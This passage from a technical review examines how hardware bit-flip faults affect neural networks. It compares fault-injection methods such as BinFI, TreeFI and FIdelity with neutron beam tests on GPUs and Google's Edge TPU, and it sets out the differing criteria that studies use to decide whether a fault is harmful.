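The main tests covered eight models and six datasets. Four models were a two-layer network and LeNet-4 for handwritten digits, a nearest-neighbour program that predicts whether patients survive, and AlexNet for CIFAR-10. The other four were related to driving: VGG11 for German traffic signs, VGG16 for photographs of vehicles, and two steering networks, Nvidia's Dave and one from the company Comma.ai. Chen and colleagues also tested the same bits exhaustively, so they knew which ones BinFI should have found.

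A steering network outputs an angle, and Chen and colleagues knew of no accepted definition of a harmful error in that angle. They set three thresholds and counted a fault as an SDC if it turned the wheel more than 5, 30 or 60 degrees from the correct angle.

| Network | Definition of an SDC | Critical share of all bits | Critical bits found by BinFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | more than 5° off | 52.9% | 99.56% |
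| Dave | more than 30° off | 48.8% | 99.84% |
| Dave | more than 60° off | 40.9% | 99.85% |
| Comma.ai | more than 5° off | 41.2% | 99.71% |
| Comma.ai | more than 30° off | 32.9% | 98.71% |
| Comma.ai | more than 60° off | 27.2% | 99.99% |
| VGG11 | wrong class | 18.0% | 99.99% |
| VGG16 | wrong class | 9.1% | 98.86% |

(For Comma.ai at 5 degrees, Chen and colleagues print 41.71%, but their counts give 41.17%.)

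On average over these eight rows, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical really were. Results for the four simpler models were similar. BinFI found every critical bit in the nearest-neighbour program and the two-layer network, which are truly monotonic.

The steering results also show that most of the harmful errors were large. Raising the threshold from 5 to 60 degrees removed less than a quarter of Dave's critical bits and about a third of Comma.ai's, so most flips that turned the wheel by more than 5 degrees turned it by more than 60. The wide fixed-point format probably explains much of this, since a single flip can change a value by up to a million.

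With the same number of injections as BinFI, random sampling found only about 19% of the critical bits. Even with as many injections as the exhaustive test, it found about 63% (the expected share is 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%), because it drew some bits repeatedly and others never. However, random sampling estimated the average SDC rate closely with a quarter of BinFI's injections. Its estimate for AlexNet was off by about 0.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues recommend random sampling to anyone who needs only the average.

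### How far the BinFI results reach

Even a small miss rate can leave many critical bits unfound. For Comma.ai at 30 degrees, BinFI missed 1.29% of the 2.68 million critical bits, or about 34,600. If a designer could protect every critical bit that BinFI found, the share of flips that cause harm would fall from 32.9% to about 0.4%. Chen and colleagues consider the misses acceptable because soft errors are rare and not every critical bit would lead to a failure.

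The lists of critical bits are also hard to use in practice, because each bit belongs to an activation computed for one image and may be harmless for the next. A chip can protect a circuit or a bit position, but not a single activation bit for a single image, so a designer would have to derive a general rule from the lists. Chen and colleagues tested only ten inputs per model, all of which the model had handled correctly without faults.

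For the larger networks, they tested one operation of each type, and in VGG16 only the first 100 values of each operation's output. Testing those 100 values still took about 13 hours per image for each operation. A search that takes a fifth as long as exhaustive testing would still need about six years per image to cover the operation with 3 million outputs.

All the main results come from one 32-bit fixed-point format, and Chen and colleagues did not test floating point. The argument should largely carry over, since a higher exponent bit still changes the value by more, but flips that produce infinity or "not a number" might disrupt the search. They also assumed that error correction or parity protects main memory, caches and registers, and they injected faults into the outputs of operations, so they have no BinFI results for corrupted weights. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues,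 2020) describes the tool they used, which builds a copy of the network's computation and corrupts values in the copy.

### Exceptions in stored weights

In *PrioriFI*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025) examined whether the higher bits of stored weights matter more than the lower ones in three small networks. One is designed for a chip that compresses data inside a particle detector at CERN, where radiation is intense. They scored each network on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that higher bits are always more sensitive than lower ones and 0 means that exceptions are as common as cases that fit the rule. The networks scored 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40.

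Weng and colleagues attribute the exceptions to later steps that mask faults, such as ReLU. For example, flipping the sign bit of a weight might push a sum far below zero, which ReLU would replace with zero, while flipping the next bit might push the sum far above zero, which ReLU would let through.

These scores don't necessarily contradict BinFI's results. BinFI compares 0-bits only with 0-bits and 1-bits only with 1-bits. It also needs the order to hold only around the boundary between harmless and critical bits, so two harmless bits in the wrong order would not affect its search. But the scores are a reason to test BinFI on weights before using it there.

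Weng and colleagues' tool, PrioriFI, first ranks the weights by the Hessian, the second derivatives that measure how sharply the network's error curves when a weight changes. It starts by flipping the top bits of the highest-ranked weights, then uses the result of each flip to choose the next. In three networks, it found half of the sensitive bits 37.5, 6.0 and 6.7 times as fast as flipping bits in random order. A fixed Hessian ranking was 22.7, 4.2 and 7.0 times as fast, so learning from earlier flips helped in two of the three networks.

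Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023), in *ISimDL*, keep random sampling but use gradients to estimate how much each bit contributes to the output, and then sample the important bits more often. Up to 60% of their first hundred injected faults were critical, and the share was up to 15 times as high as with uniform sampling. They report a precision of only about 80% for BinFI and a similar tool, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 99.63%. The two groups probably define precision differently. Colucci and colleagues appear to measure the share of injected faults that are critical, while Chen and colleagues measure the share of bits marked as critical that really are. Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys instead train a second program on the results of a random sample to predict which untested bits are critical.

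### Bayesian fault injection

In *Towards a Bayesian Approach for Assessing Fault Tolerance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Banerjee, Cyriac and colleagues proposed BDLFI, a method that aims to find the distribution of a network's accuracy under random bit flips instead of looking for individual bits. They assume that every bit of the network's weights, inputs and activations flips independently with probability p. Each weight and each neuron's output then has a range of possible values with known probabilities.

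Banerjee and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program generates a long series of bit-flip patterns, choosing each one based on the last, so that in the long run each pattern appears in proportion to its probability. The program records the network's accuracy as it goes. Banerjee and colleagues stop when further samples no longer change the result, and they regard this as a test of completeness that ordinary fault injection lacks.

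That test can miss a rare, disastrous pattern, because the results can settle before the program encounters it. It is also unclear how much the chain adds, since independent bit flips are easy to draw directly. A chain would be more useful if it steered towards patterns that damage the network. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes an injector along these lines, which uses the network's accuracy to guide sampling.

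Banerjee and colleagues tried BDLFI on a small fully connected network and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, both in 32-bit floating point. As in Ares, classification error stayed almost flat at low values of p and then rose steeply. In the small network, faults were most likely to change the network's prediction for inputs near the boundary between two classes.

They dispute the 2017 finding by Li and colleagues that a fault's effect depends on the depth of the layer. In ResNet-18, they found no direct relationship between the faulty layer and the classification error, and they suspect that Li and colleagues saw one only because random fault injection covered too little of the network.

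The choice of networks is a more likely explanation. In the 2017 study, only the two networks with local response normalisation had low SDC rates in their early layers. ResNet-18 has no such step, so if Li and colleagues' explanation is right, its results should be level across layers. Banerjee and colleagues also corrupted stored values, often several at once, while the 2017 layer comparison used single faults in the datapath. Their paper is two pages long, and they describe the results as preliminary.

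### Sampling methods checked against exhaustive tests

Later statistical methods are better supported because researchers compared them with exhaustive tests. Ruospo and colleagues spent 37 days testing every stuck-at fault in the weights of ResNet-20 and 54 days on MobileNetV2. Half of these faults do nothing, because the bit sticks at the value it already has. In ResNet-20, 1.16% of the faults were harmful, which corresponds to about 2.3% of actual bit flips.

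To compare bits and layers fairly, Ruospo and colleagues drew a separate sample for each bit position in each layer. With p set to 0.5 throughout, this required 4,885,760 injections, or 28% of all the faults in ResNet-20. They then estimated p from the weights instead. For each bit position, they calculated how much a flip changes a weight on average, and they assigned a low p to positions where the change is very small. This reduced the total to 207,837 injections, or 1.2% of all the faults. The average margin of error per layer was 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.57 for the single network-wide sample.

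The 2025 study by Ruospo and colleagues instead adjusts p as results come in. In one run on ResNet-20, they injected 670 faults, found a harmful share of 1.32%, and calculated from that figure that they needed only 206 more. The final estimate was 1.28%, with a margin of just under one percentage point. It took few injections but is imprecise, since the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. For a margin of 0.1 points, the method needed about 70,000 injections instead of 1.5 million. They state that their aim is not to find all the critical faults.

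Bires and colleagues improved the sampling further by taking the corrupted value into account as well as the bit position, since the same flip can enlarge one number and shrink another. Their tool, TreeFI, divides the values in each layer into ranges within which a given flip has a similar effect. It then distributes the injections so that

injections in a range ∝ W × √(r × (1 − r))

where W is the share of values in that range and r is a risk score between 0 and 1, based on how far the flip moves the value. Common ranges get more injections, and so do those where the outcome is hardest to predict. To obtain the overall failure rate, TreeFI weights the measured rate in each range by W.

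An exhaustive test of the activations in ResNet8, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, took about 9.4 million injections. TreeFI used 34,934 and identified the same bit positions and layers as the most vulnerable, with errors well within the target of one percentage point. It took 28 minutes, while the method that Ruospo and colleagues designed for weights took more than seven hours on the same activations. When Bires and colleagues applied TreeFI to weights, which vary less in size than activations, it needed 6 to 18 times fewer injections than the earlier method, compared with up to 72 times fewer for activations.

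## Checking simulated faults against real hardware

Better sampling makes software fault-injection results more precise, but it cannot show whether the injected faults resemble real ones. Nearly all the software studies flip one bit in one number, whereas a particle striking a real chip may hit a circuit that feeds many calculations at once.

Researchers have tested the one-bit assumption in two ways. Some put working chips in a neutron beam and compared the outputs with correct ones. Others simulated a chip's circuits in detail and traced how a bit flip there changed the network's values.

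### From a neutron beam to a failure rate

Fernando Fernandes dos Santos, Paolo Rech and various colleagues ran the beam tests described below, most of them at ChipIR in Britain and LANSCE in the United States. The neutrons there have a similar range of energies to natural ones but are far more numerous. In the GPU tests, about 3.5 million neutrons hit each square centimetre every second, compared with about 13 an hour at sea level. One hour in the beam therefore equals roughly 110,000 years of natural exposure.

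During a test, the chip repeatedly runs the same network on known images, and a computer outside the beam compares each output with the correct one. If the program hangs, a monitoring program restarts it. If the whole machine stops responding, a remote switch turns the power off and on. The researchers kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs so that two neutrons would almost never corrupt the same run.

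Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, in *Understanding and Improving GPUs’ Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation* (2023), explain how to turn the counts into a failure rate:

cross-section = errors ÷ neutrons per cm²

FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹

The cross-section is an area that can be pictured as the part of the chip where a neutron hit would cause an error. Multiplying it by the natural flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, and by a billion hours, gives the error rate in FIT. A slower program doesn't have a higher FIT rate, because a program that runs twice as long receives twice as many neutrons and has twice as many errors, so its errors per hour stay the same. A program that uses more of the chip at the same time does have a higher rate.

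The researchers published only relative rates for GPUs because the absolute rates are commercially sensitive. Their GPU results therefore can't be compared with the automotive limit of 10 FIT.

### Tolerable and critical errors

*Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* (2018) reports beam tests of three networks on three generations of Nvidia GPU. YOLO and Faster R-CNN are object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. The third network, a residual network (ResNet), classifies the whole picture.

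In these tests, any difference in the output counts as an SDC, however small. The researchers call an SDC critical if it changes the classification or the detected objects, and tolerable if it changes only the output numbers. In *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars* (Rech, 2022), a slightly altered box around a pedestrian is an example of a tolerable SDC, while failing to detect the pedestrian or reporting an elephant that isn't there is critical. In 2017, Li and colleagues used "SDC" to mean a changed top class, which would be a critical SDC here.

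On a Tesla K40 GPU without error correction, only 5% to 8% of silent data corruptions (SDCs) were critical, depending on the network. This supports the belief that networks tolerate most errors. Crashes were more common than SDCs, and a study that injects faults only into weights and activations will miss most crashes.

The beam tests also showed that a single fault tended to spread to several of the GPU's threads, the thousands of small computations it runs in parallel. Each thread typically produces a few of a layer's output values. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together. The threads in a warp share a scheduler, so one fault there can corrupt many results.

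### Errors that ECC leaves behind

The K40 can apply ECC to its registers, caches and shared on-chip memory. According to the 2018 study's abstract, ECC "dramatically reduces" the number of SDCs but does not reduce the number of critical ones. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model*, give the overall reduction for each network, and Rech's slides give the critical share with and without ECC. Together these figures show how the number of critical errors changed:

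| Network | SDC rate with ECC (without = 100) | Critical share without ECC | Critical share with ECC | Critical errors with ECC (without = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 21 | 8% | 61% | 160 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6 | 5% | 25% | 68 |
| ResNet | 22 | 8% | 16% | 44 |

By this calculation, the abstract understates how much ECC helped two of the three networks. ECC removed about a third of Faster R-CNN's critical errors and more than half of ResNet's. The apparent increase in YOLO's critical errors is probably due to chance, since they were rare without ECC and ECC has no obvious way of causing them. But in all three networks, ECC removed a much larger share of the tolerable errors than of the critical ones.

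(A longer version of the 2022 paper describes the SDC rates with ECC as 21%, 13.6% and 22% "less" than without it. That must be a slip. If ECC had removed only 21% of YOLO's SDCs, critical errors would have risen sixfold. The lower rates in the table also fit the group's statement that ECC cut tolerable errors by about an order of magnitude.)

ECC has this uneven effect because it repairs only stored values. Faults in the arithmetic units, the scheduler and other control circuits remain, and these are more likely to corrupt many values together. ECC also raised the crash rate of these networks by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it detects two flipped bits in one word, which it can't repair. In a car, stopping the program is usually better than giving a wrong answer without a warning.

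### Patterns of wrong values

To see what the remaining faults do, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, put GPUs in the beam while they multiplied large matrices. Matrix multiplication made up 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks they tested, because GPU software turns a convolution into a multiplication of two matrices. They sorted the faulty results into four patterns:

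- **Single:** one wrong element in the output matrix.
- **Line:** several wrong elements in one row or column.
- **Square:** four or more wrong elements in a rectangular block.
- **Random:** several wrong elements with no clear arrangement.

Most faults corrupted more than one element. Rech reports that 43% of faults in convolutions on GPUs corrupted a single element, 45% a square of elements and 12% a line. The errors ranged in size from less than a hundred-millionth of the correct value to more than 100 times that value.

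Square errors occur because a GPU splits a large multiplication into small blocks, or tiles, and gives each to one of its processors. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong processor, or some threads fail to wait for the others, much of a tile can be wrong. Faults in registers and caches usually produce single or line errors, and ECC repairs most of those, so a larger share of the errors that remain with ECC on is square. The researchers consider this pattern potentially the most harmful for a network.

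The beam tests alone could only suggest a link between the scheduler and blocks of errors. Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, tested this link by injecting more than 1.5 million faults into a circuit-level model of a GPU. Among faults that caused an SDC, those in the scheduler corrupted an average of 28 of the 32 threads in a warp. Those in the pipeline registers, which hold values between processing steps, corrupted 18, and those in the ordinary arithmetic units corrupted one.

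Even when only one value was wrong, it rarely had just one wrong bit. In the large majority of cases, about 24 of its bits were wrong. A flip partway through a multiplication can change many bits of the result, just as one wrong digit partway through long multiplication can change many digits of the answer.

The simulated GPU is based on an old Nvidia design, the G80, and newer schedulers may behave differently. The simulation also suggests that the arithmetic units cause most SDCs, because they are large and their faults often reach the output. Faults that corrupt a single thread are therefore still common, as the 43% share of single errors in the beam tests also indicates.

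### Imitating beam faults in software

In their 2022 study of the fault model, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce the beam results in software. They modified NVBitFI, the tool that corrupts the results of GPU instructions, to inject four kinds of fault into YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO:

1. one flipped bit in one result
2. a random value in place of one result
3. random values in place of a result in every thread of a warp
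4. zeros in place of a result in every thread of a warp

In single precision, a flipped bit changed YOLOv3's output in 2.9% of cases, and a warp of zeros changed it in 4.0%. One random value caused a critical SDC in 39.0% of cases, and a warp of random values did so in 50.1%. A single random value, which in floating point can be enormous, did more harm than a whole warp of zeros, so the number of wrong values mattered less than what they were.

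Critical SDCs were 8.66 times as common with all four kinds of fault combined as with single flips alone, and 3.53 times as common in half precision. The researchers report that the combined results came very close to the beam measurements and conclude that single flips are unrealistic for GPUs.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. In the beam, 27% of the SDCs in single-precision YOLOv3 were critical. The published injection figures are consistent with each other only if their percentages are shares of all injected faults, including the many that had no effect. If so, the comparison is between a share of SDCs and a share of all faults. The study also injected the same number of faults of each kind, although nobody knows how often each kind occurs in a real GPU. It used only video frames that had produced critical errors in the beam, and those frames may be more susceptible than others.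 The patterns in the matrix tests don't depend on any of these choices, so they are better evidence against the single-flip model than the factor of 8.66.

Single flips can still be useful for estimating how often a GPU gives wrong answers. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021) used them to predict the failure rates of 15 programs, including two versions of YOLO. They measured in the beam how often each common type of instruction went wrong, then injected single flips to find how often such an error reached the program's output. They multiplied the two figures and adjusted the result for how busy the program kept the GPU.

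Most of the predicted SDC rates were within a factor of five of the measured ones. The detectors were among the harder programs to predict. On the K40 without ECC, the measured SDC rate was 12 times the predicted rate for YOLOv2 but a seventh of it for YOLOv3. The crash predictions were much less accurate. Measured crash rates averaged between 60 and 46,700 times the predicted rates, depending on the GPU and whether ECC was on. Most crashes seem to begin in circuits that software injection can't reach.

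### Google's Edge TPU

Faults behave differently in a chip designed only for neural networks. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested the Coral Edge TPU, an accelerator for cheap, low-power devices that is much smaller than Google's data-centre TPUs. The Coral calculates with 8-bit integers in a grid of multiply-and-add units, and its input buffers have no ECC. Its total exposure in the high-energy beam equalled more than 30 million years at sea level.

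In tests of single convolutions, 91% of SDCs changed an output value by exactly one, for example from 80 to 81. Flipping a random bit of an 8-bit output would change it by one only one time in eight. The changes were probably this small because the chip adds up products in longer numbers and then scales the sum down to 8 bits, which shrinks most errors. Between 52% and 74% of the SDCs affected only one output value, depending on the size and type of convolution. The researchers suggest that errors spread less than on a GPU because the chip performs the whole multiplication as one instruction instead of a long sequence.

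Very few of these errors changed a prediction. The table gives failure rates for four networks, calculated from their published cross-sections. The last column is the SDC rate multiplied by the critical share.

| Network | Task | SDC rate (FIT) | Critical share | Critical SDC rate (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | classification | 235 | 0.06% | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | classification | 219 | 0.11% | 0.24 |
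| MobileNet v2 | detection | 716 | 0.69% | 4.9 |
| MobileDet | detection | 713 | 4.73% | 34 |

(The study itself gives ResNet-50 about 270 FIT, somewhat more than its plotted cross-section implies.)

Even a small change in the 1,000 class scores counts as an SDC, but a classifier's answer depends only on the highest few. A detector must also get the position and size of each box right. The researchers count a detection error as critical if the number or class of objects changes, or if a faulty box overlaps the correct one by less than half. MobileDet has half as many output values as MobileNet, so each one matters more. The researchers think this is why a higher share of its SDCs are critical.

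The classifiers' shares of critical SDCs are probably based on very few events. An equal split of the beam exposure among the 16 tests would give ResNet-50 about 3,600 SDCs, and 0.11% of those is about four. The difference between 0.06% and 0.11% therefore means little, but the gap between these classifiers and MobileDet is too large to be chance.

Crashes were also rare on the Coral. ResNet-50 had about 30 SDCs for every crash, whereas on the GPUs crashes outnumbered SDCs. A small accelerator has less scheduling and control circuitry than a GPU, and in these tests the computer that managed it was outside the beam.

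### FIdelity

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) proposed a faster alternative to circuit simulation. Researchers work out from an accelerator's design how each circuit fault would change a layer's output, then inject that change in ordinary neural-network software.

Their method covers flip-flops, the one-bit stores that hold values between steps of a calculation. For each group of flip-flops, the researchers work out which outputs a bit flip would corrupt and what the wrong values would be. They define the "reuse factor" as the largest number of outputs that one flip can corrupt. To calculate it, they need to know which multipliers and adders receive the flip-flop's value, how many clock cycles those units use it for, and which outputs the units compute during those cycles. A block diagram and a description of the chip's schedule usually provide enough information.

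He and colleagues studied a version of NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has published. The chip sends each input value to 16 multipliers at once. Each multiplier works on a different output channel, so a bit flip in the input corrupts 16 outputs, one at the same position in each of 16 channels. Each weight stays in place for 16 cycles while the inputs change. A flip in the weight during that time corrupts only the outputs still to be computed, so one to 16 neighbouring outputs in one channel are wrong.

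For a convolutional layer, the whole chip divides up as follows:

| What the flip-flops hold | Share of flip-flops | Effect of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| inputs and weights on their way to the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | every output that uses the value is wrong |
| inputs between the buffer and the multipliers | 16.2% | 16 outputs are wrong |
| weights between the buffer and the multipliers | 21.6% | 1 to 16 outputs are wrong |
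| partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 output is wrong |
| local control signals | 5.7% | 1 output takes a random value |
| global control settings | 11.3% | a large number of outputs are wrong |

A local control signal might indicate to the next circuit whether a multiplier's result is ready. If the signal flips, that circuit may skip a result or use an unfinished one. Global control settings include the size of a layer, the number format and the memory addresses of the weights. If one of these settings is wrong, the chip may perform the wrong calculation for the entire layer. He and colleagues found that when about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong, the network's answer was correct only about 15% of the time. They therefore count every flip in an active global control flip-flop as a failure.

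### The check against circuit simulation

He and colleagues compared their predictions with 60,000 faults in a circuit-level simulation of NVDLA, 10,000 in each of six layers from different networks. Of these faults, 10,028 corrupted the layer's output or made the simulated chip hang, and the rest had no effect.

Of these, 8,262 were datapath faults, and the software model reproduced the wrong outputs and their values exactly in every case. For the 138 local control faults, it always identified which output was wrong but not its value, because it substitutes a random number. The rule for global control faults was slightly too strict, since about 9.5% of them did not change the network's final answer.

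This check is much more detailed than the earlier comparison of Ares with a real chip, which covered only average accuracy and errors in weight memory. However, it still compares one simulation with another. It tested individual faults, not the overall failure rate, because the researchers estimated that measuring that rate by circuit simulation would take more than 100 million processor hours.

They then ran 46 million injections in software, on three image classifiers, the detector Yolo and a translation network. For Yolo, they counted an output as wrong if its precision score changed by more than 10%, and found a failure rate of 9.5 FIT. That is just under the combined limit for all the chips that drive a car, but NVDLA's flip-flops take up only about 2% of that chip area. In proportion to area, their share of the limit is 0.2 FIT, and their failure rate is almost 50 times that.

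Global control faults contributed the most to the failure rate. Protecting all the global control flip-flops would still leave the three classifiers above 0.2 FIT because of faults in the datapath and local control.

For comparison, He and colleagues also injected one-bit flips into the network's values. This method underestimated the failure rate by up to 25 times. They don't break the gap down by cause, but much of it probably comes from global control faults, which a flip in a weight or activation can't represent.

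### Assumptions that hold and assumptions that fail

The single-flip model that Hong and colleagues used is sound for stored weights. A particle occasionally flips more than one bit in a word, but Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put the share of such cases at about 2% for a GPU's registers. The bigger limitation is that Hong and colleagues' results matter mainly for memory without ECC.

The hardware tests also support the idea that large errors do the most damage. In the FIdelity experiments on half-precision classifiers, a single wrong output changed the prediction in under 4% of cases when it was off by 100 or less, and in over 45% when it was off by more. The Coral's tiny errors rarely changed a classifier's answer. The 2018 GPU study found that modified pooling layers could detect up to 98% of critical SDCs. According to Rech, these layers check for values more than ten times as large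 as any in a fault-free run. Range checks such as Ranger's should therefore catch many real faults, including some that corrupt a whole block of values.

Ranger's own test results are harder to apply to GPUs. Chen and colleagues simulated the faults that remain despite ECC by flipping bits in the outputs of operations. On a GPU, many of those faults corrupt a block of outputs, or many bits of one output. Some could also leave a block of ordinary-looking values in the wrong place, which a range check would not detect. Checksums may work better for these errors. The 2018 study added a row and a column of sums to the matrices so that the GPU could detect a wrong product even if its values were in the normal range. This method corrected more than 87% of critical SDCs.

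BinFI's lists of critical bits have a further limitation, since they don't show what happens when 24 bits of a number change together.

The 2017 study probably underestimated the danger of faults in processing elements. Li and colleagues assumed that a flip in a datapath latch affects only one sum. In NVDLA, this is true of partial sums and outputs but not of most inputs and weights. It isn't always true in designs like Eyeriss either, because neighbouring processing elements pass weights to each other. The study also left out control circuits, which make up 17% of NVDLA's flip-flops and account for the largest share of its failure rate.

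No single correction factor fits all the software studies. In FIdelity, He and colleagues found that simple flips underestimated failures by up to 25 times, but the circuit-level GPU study found an average underestimate of only 18% across eight programs. The results differ so much partly because FIdelity's failure rate includes global control faults, while the GPU study compared different errors in the results of instructions. Instruction-level injection, which Chai and colleagues later used on language models, can't inject faults directly into the scheduler.

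## How the studies decided which faults were harmful

Some of the disagreement between studies comes only from how they scored a fault.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | What counts as harm | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Changed top class (SDC-1) | the first-ranked class differs from the clean run | Li and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Top class outside the original top five (SDC-5) | the new first-ranked class was sixth or lower in the clean run | Li and colleagues |
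| Shifted confidence (SDC-10%, SDC-20%) | the score of the first-ranked class moves by more than 10% or 20% | Li and colleagues |
| Accuracy drop over a test set | fewer answers match the true labels | Reagen and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |
| Tolerable or critical SDC | any change is an SDC; it is critical if the class or the detected objects change | Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues |
| Steering error | the angle is off by more than a set number of degrees | Chen and colleagues |

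Several of these criteria need a threshold, which researchers have set by judgement. Hong and colleagues set theirs at a loss of 10% of the original accuracy. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of a small accelerator disturbed by electromagnetic pulses, uses two thresholds, changes in accuracy of 1 and 50 percentage points. Its test set has 512 images, so a fault that causes five more misclassifications counts as no change.

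In their tests of TensorFI, Chen and colleagues counted a fault in a steering network as harmful if it changed the steering angle by more than a set threshold, and they used thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. The lowest threshold in the BinFI experiments was 5 degrees. Even without faults, the Comma.ai network in the TensorFI tests was off by 12.64 degrees on average. With a 5-degree threshold, some faults therefore count as harmful even though they move the wheel by less than the network's average error.

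The studies also use different names for the same outcome. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024) calls an SDC that leaves the prediction unchanged "safe", while the beam studies call it "tolerable".

### One output under five faults

Take a constructed example with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The picture shows a truck, and five different faults change the network's scores, given here in per cent:

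| Run | Truck | Car | Ship | Aeroplane | Horse | Bird | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fault A | 58 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fault B | 69 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fault C | 39 | 41 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fault D | 15 | 15 | 8 | 53 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fault E | 15 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 61 | 3 |

An accuracy drop needs many images and a steering error needs an angle, so neither applies here. The other criteria give these verdicts:

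| Criterion | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam tests | tolerable | tolerable | critical | critical | critical |
| SDC-1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| SDC-5 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| SDC-10% | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SDC-20% | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Change in loss | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The confidence tests give the oddest results. Fault B counts as an SDC-10% even though it raises the network's confidence in the right answer. Fault E changes the prediction from truck to bird, but neither test counts it as an SDC because the highest score rises only from 60% to 61%. The 2017 definition could also be read as tracking the truck's own score, which falls from 60% to 15%. Both tests would then count fault E as an SDC.

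In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) wanted a measure that also uses the runs in which the top class stays the same. Their measure, shown in the last row, is the absolute difference in loss between the faulty run and the clean one, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the true class. For fault C, this is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 0.43. Faults D and E have equal values because the truck's score is 15% in both.

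Mahmoud and colleagues used the change in loss to rank the vulnerability of feature maps, the grids of activations that filters produce. Changed predictions are rare, so ranking by them takes many injections. In ResNet50, the change in loss gave a stable ranking with about a tenth of the work. The change in loss is therefore useful for deciding what to protect, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

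### Clean prediction or true label

Now suppose the picture in the example really shows a car. The clean run's answer is then wrong, and fault C corrects it. The 2017 study would count this as an SDC because the answer differs from the clean run's, but Ares would count it as one more correct answer because it matches the true label.

Faults sometimes correct a network's wrong answer. *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) lists some examples. One network had classified a limousine as a minibus, and one of the 11 faults that changed this answer changed it to "limousine". The network had also classified a street sign as a parking meter and a scuba diver as a snorkel. Two of the 14 faults that changed the street sign answer corrected it, and so did one of the ten that changed the scuba diver answer.

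The two baselines differ partly because a fault can correct a wrong answer, and partly because it can replace one wrong answer with another. AlexNet classifies about 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If a fault changes its answer for 20 out of 1,000 photographs, affecting right and wrong answers alike, about 11 right answers become wrong. Of the nine wrong answers, perhaps one becomes right and the others change to a different wrong class. By the first baseline, the fault has changed 2% of predictions. By the second, it has lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so it looks half as harmful.

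Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out every image that the network misclassifies without a fault. Geissler and colleagues did this, and so did Mahmoud and colleagues, who describe their baseline as the clean prediction in one place and the dataset's label in another. The two are the same for the images they kept.

In the results of Laskar and colleagues, the excluded images were easier to disturb in some models and harder in others. They injected 3,000 faults into each model on images it had classified correctly and, it appears, another 3,000 on images it had misclassified. In VGG16 on ImageNet, 3.43% of the faults on correctly classified images changed the prediction, compared with 3.87% on misclassified ones. In InceptionV3, the rates were 2.33% and 1.37%. A network is often unsure when it is wrong, so misclassified images should be easier to disturb if many harmful faults change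 only close decisions. The mixed results are what one would expect if most harmful faults instead change the output drastically.

### All faults or only the active ones

A particle can also hit a circuit that holds nothing the network needs at that moment. Li and colleagues left such faults out of their SDC probabilities, as did Chen and colleagues when they tested Ranger. By contrast, *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an accelerator for satellites, reports outcomes for all 100,000 faults injected into the circuit in each scenario, most of which had no effect.

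This choice can change a reported rate severalfold. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, measured how much of one accelerator was in use while it ran ResNet-18, and the answer was 37%. If 2% of the faults in active circuits changed the prediction, the rate for all faults would be

0.37 × 0.02 ≈ 0.7%

Both figures are correct, but they are not interchangeable in a failure-rate calculation. Li and colleagues multiplied a probability for active faults by the full size of each component, which overstates the failure rate if part of the component is idle.

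Mahmoud and colleagues keep the two steps apart:

vulnerability = chance that the fault starts here × chance that it reaches the output

They set the first factor to a feature map's share of all multiply-and-add operations and measure the second by injecting faults. Anyone with better data about the chip can then replace the first factor without repeating the injections.

Geissler and colleagues count runs that produce infinity or "not a number" separately from SDCs, because a system can easily detect these values. They assume the car can then repeat the computation or switch to a fallback. Most SDC rates also leave out crashes. In the circuit simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, between 4.8% and 7.1% of faults caused a crash, depending on the network.

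### Average or worst case

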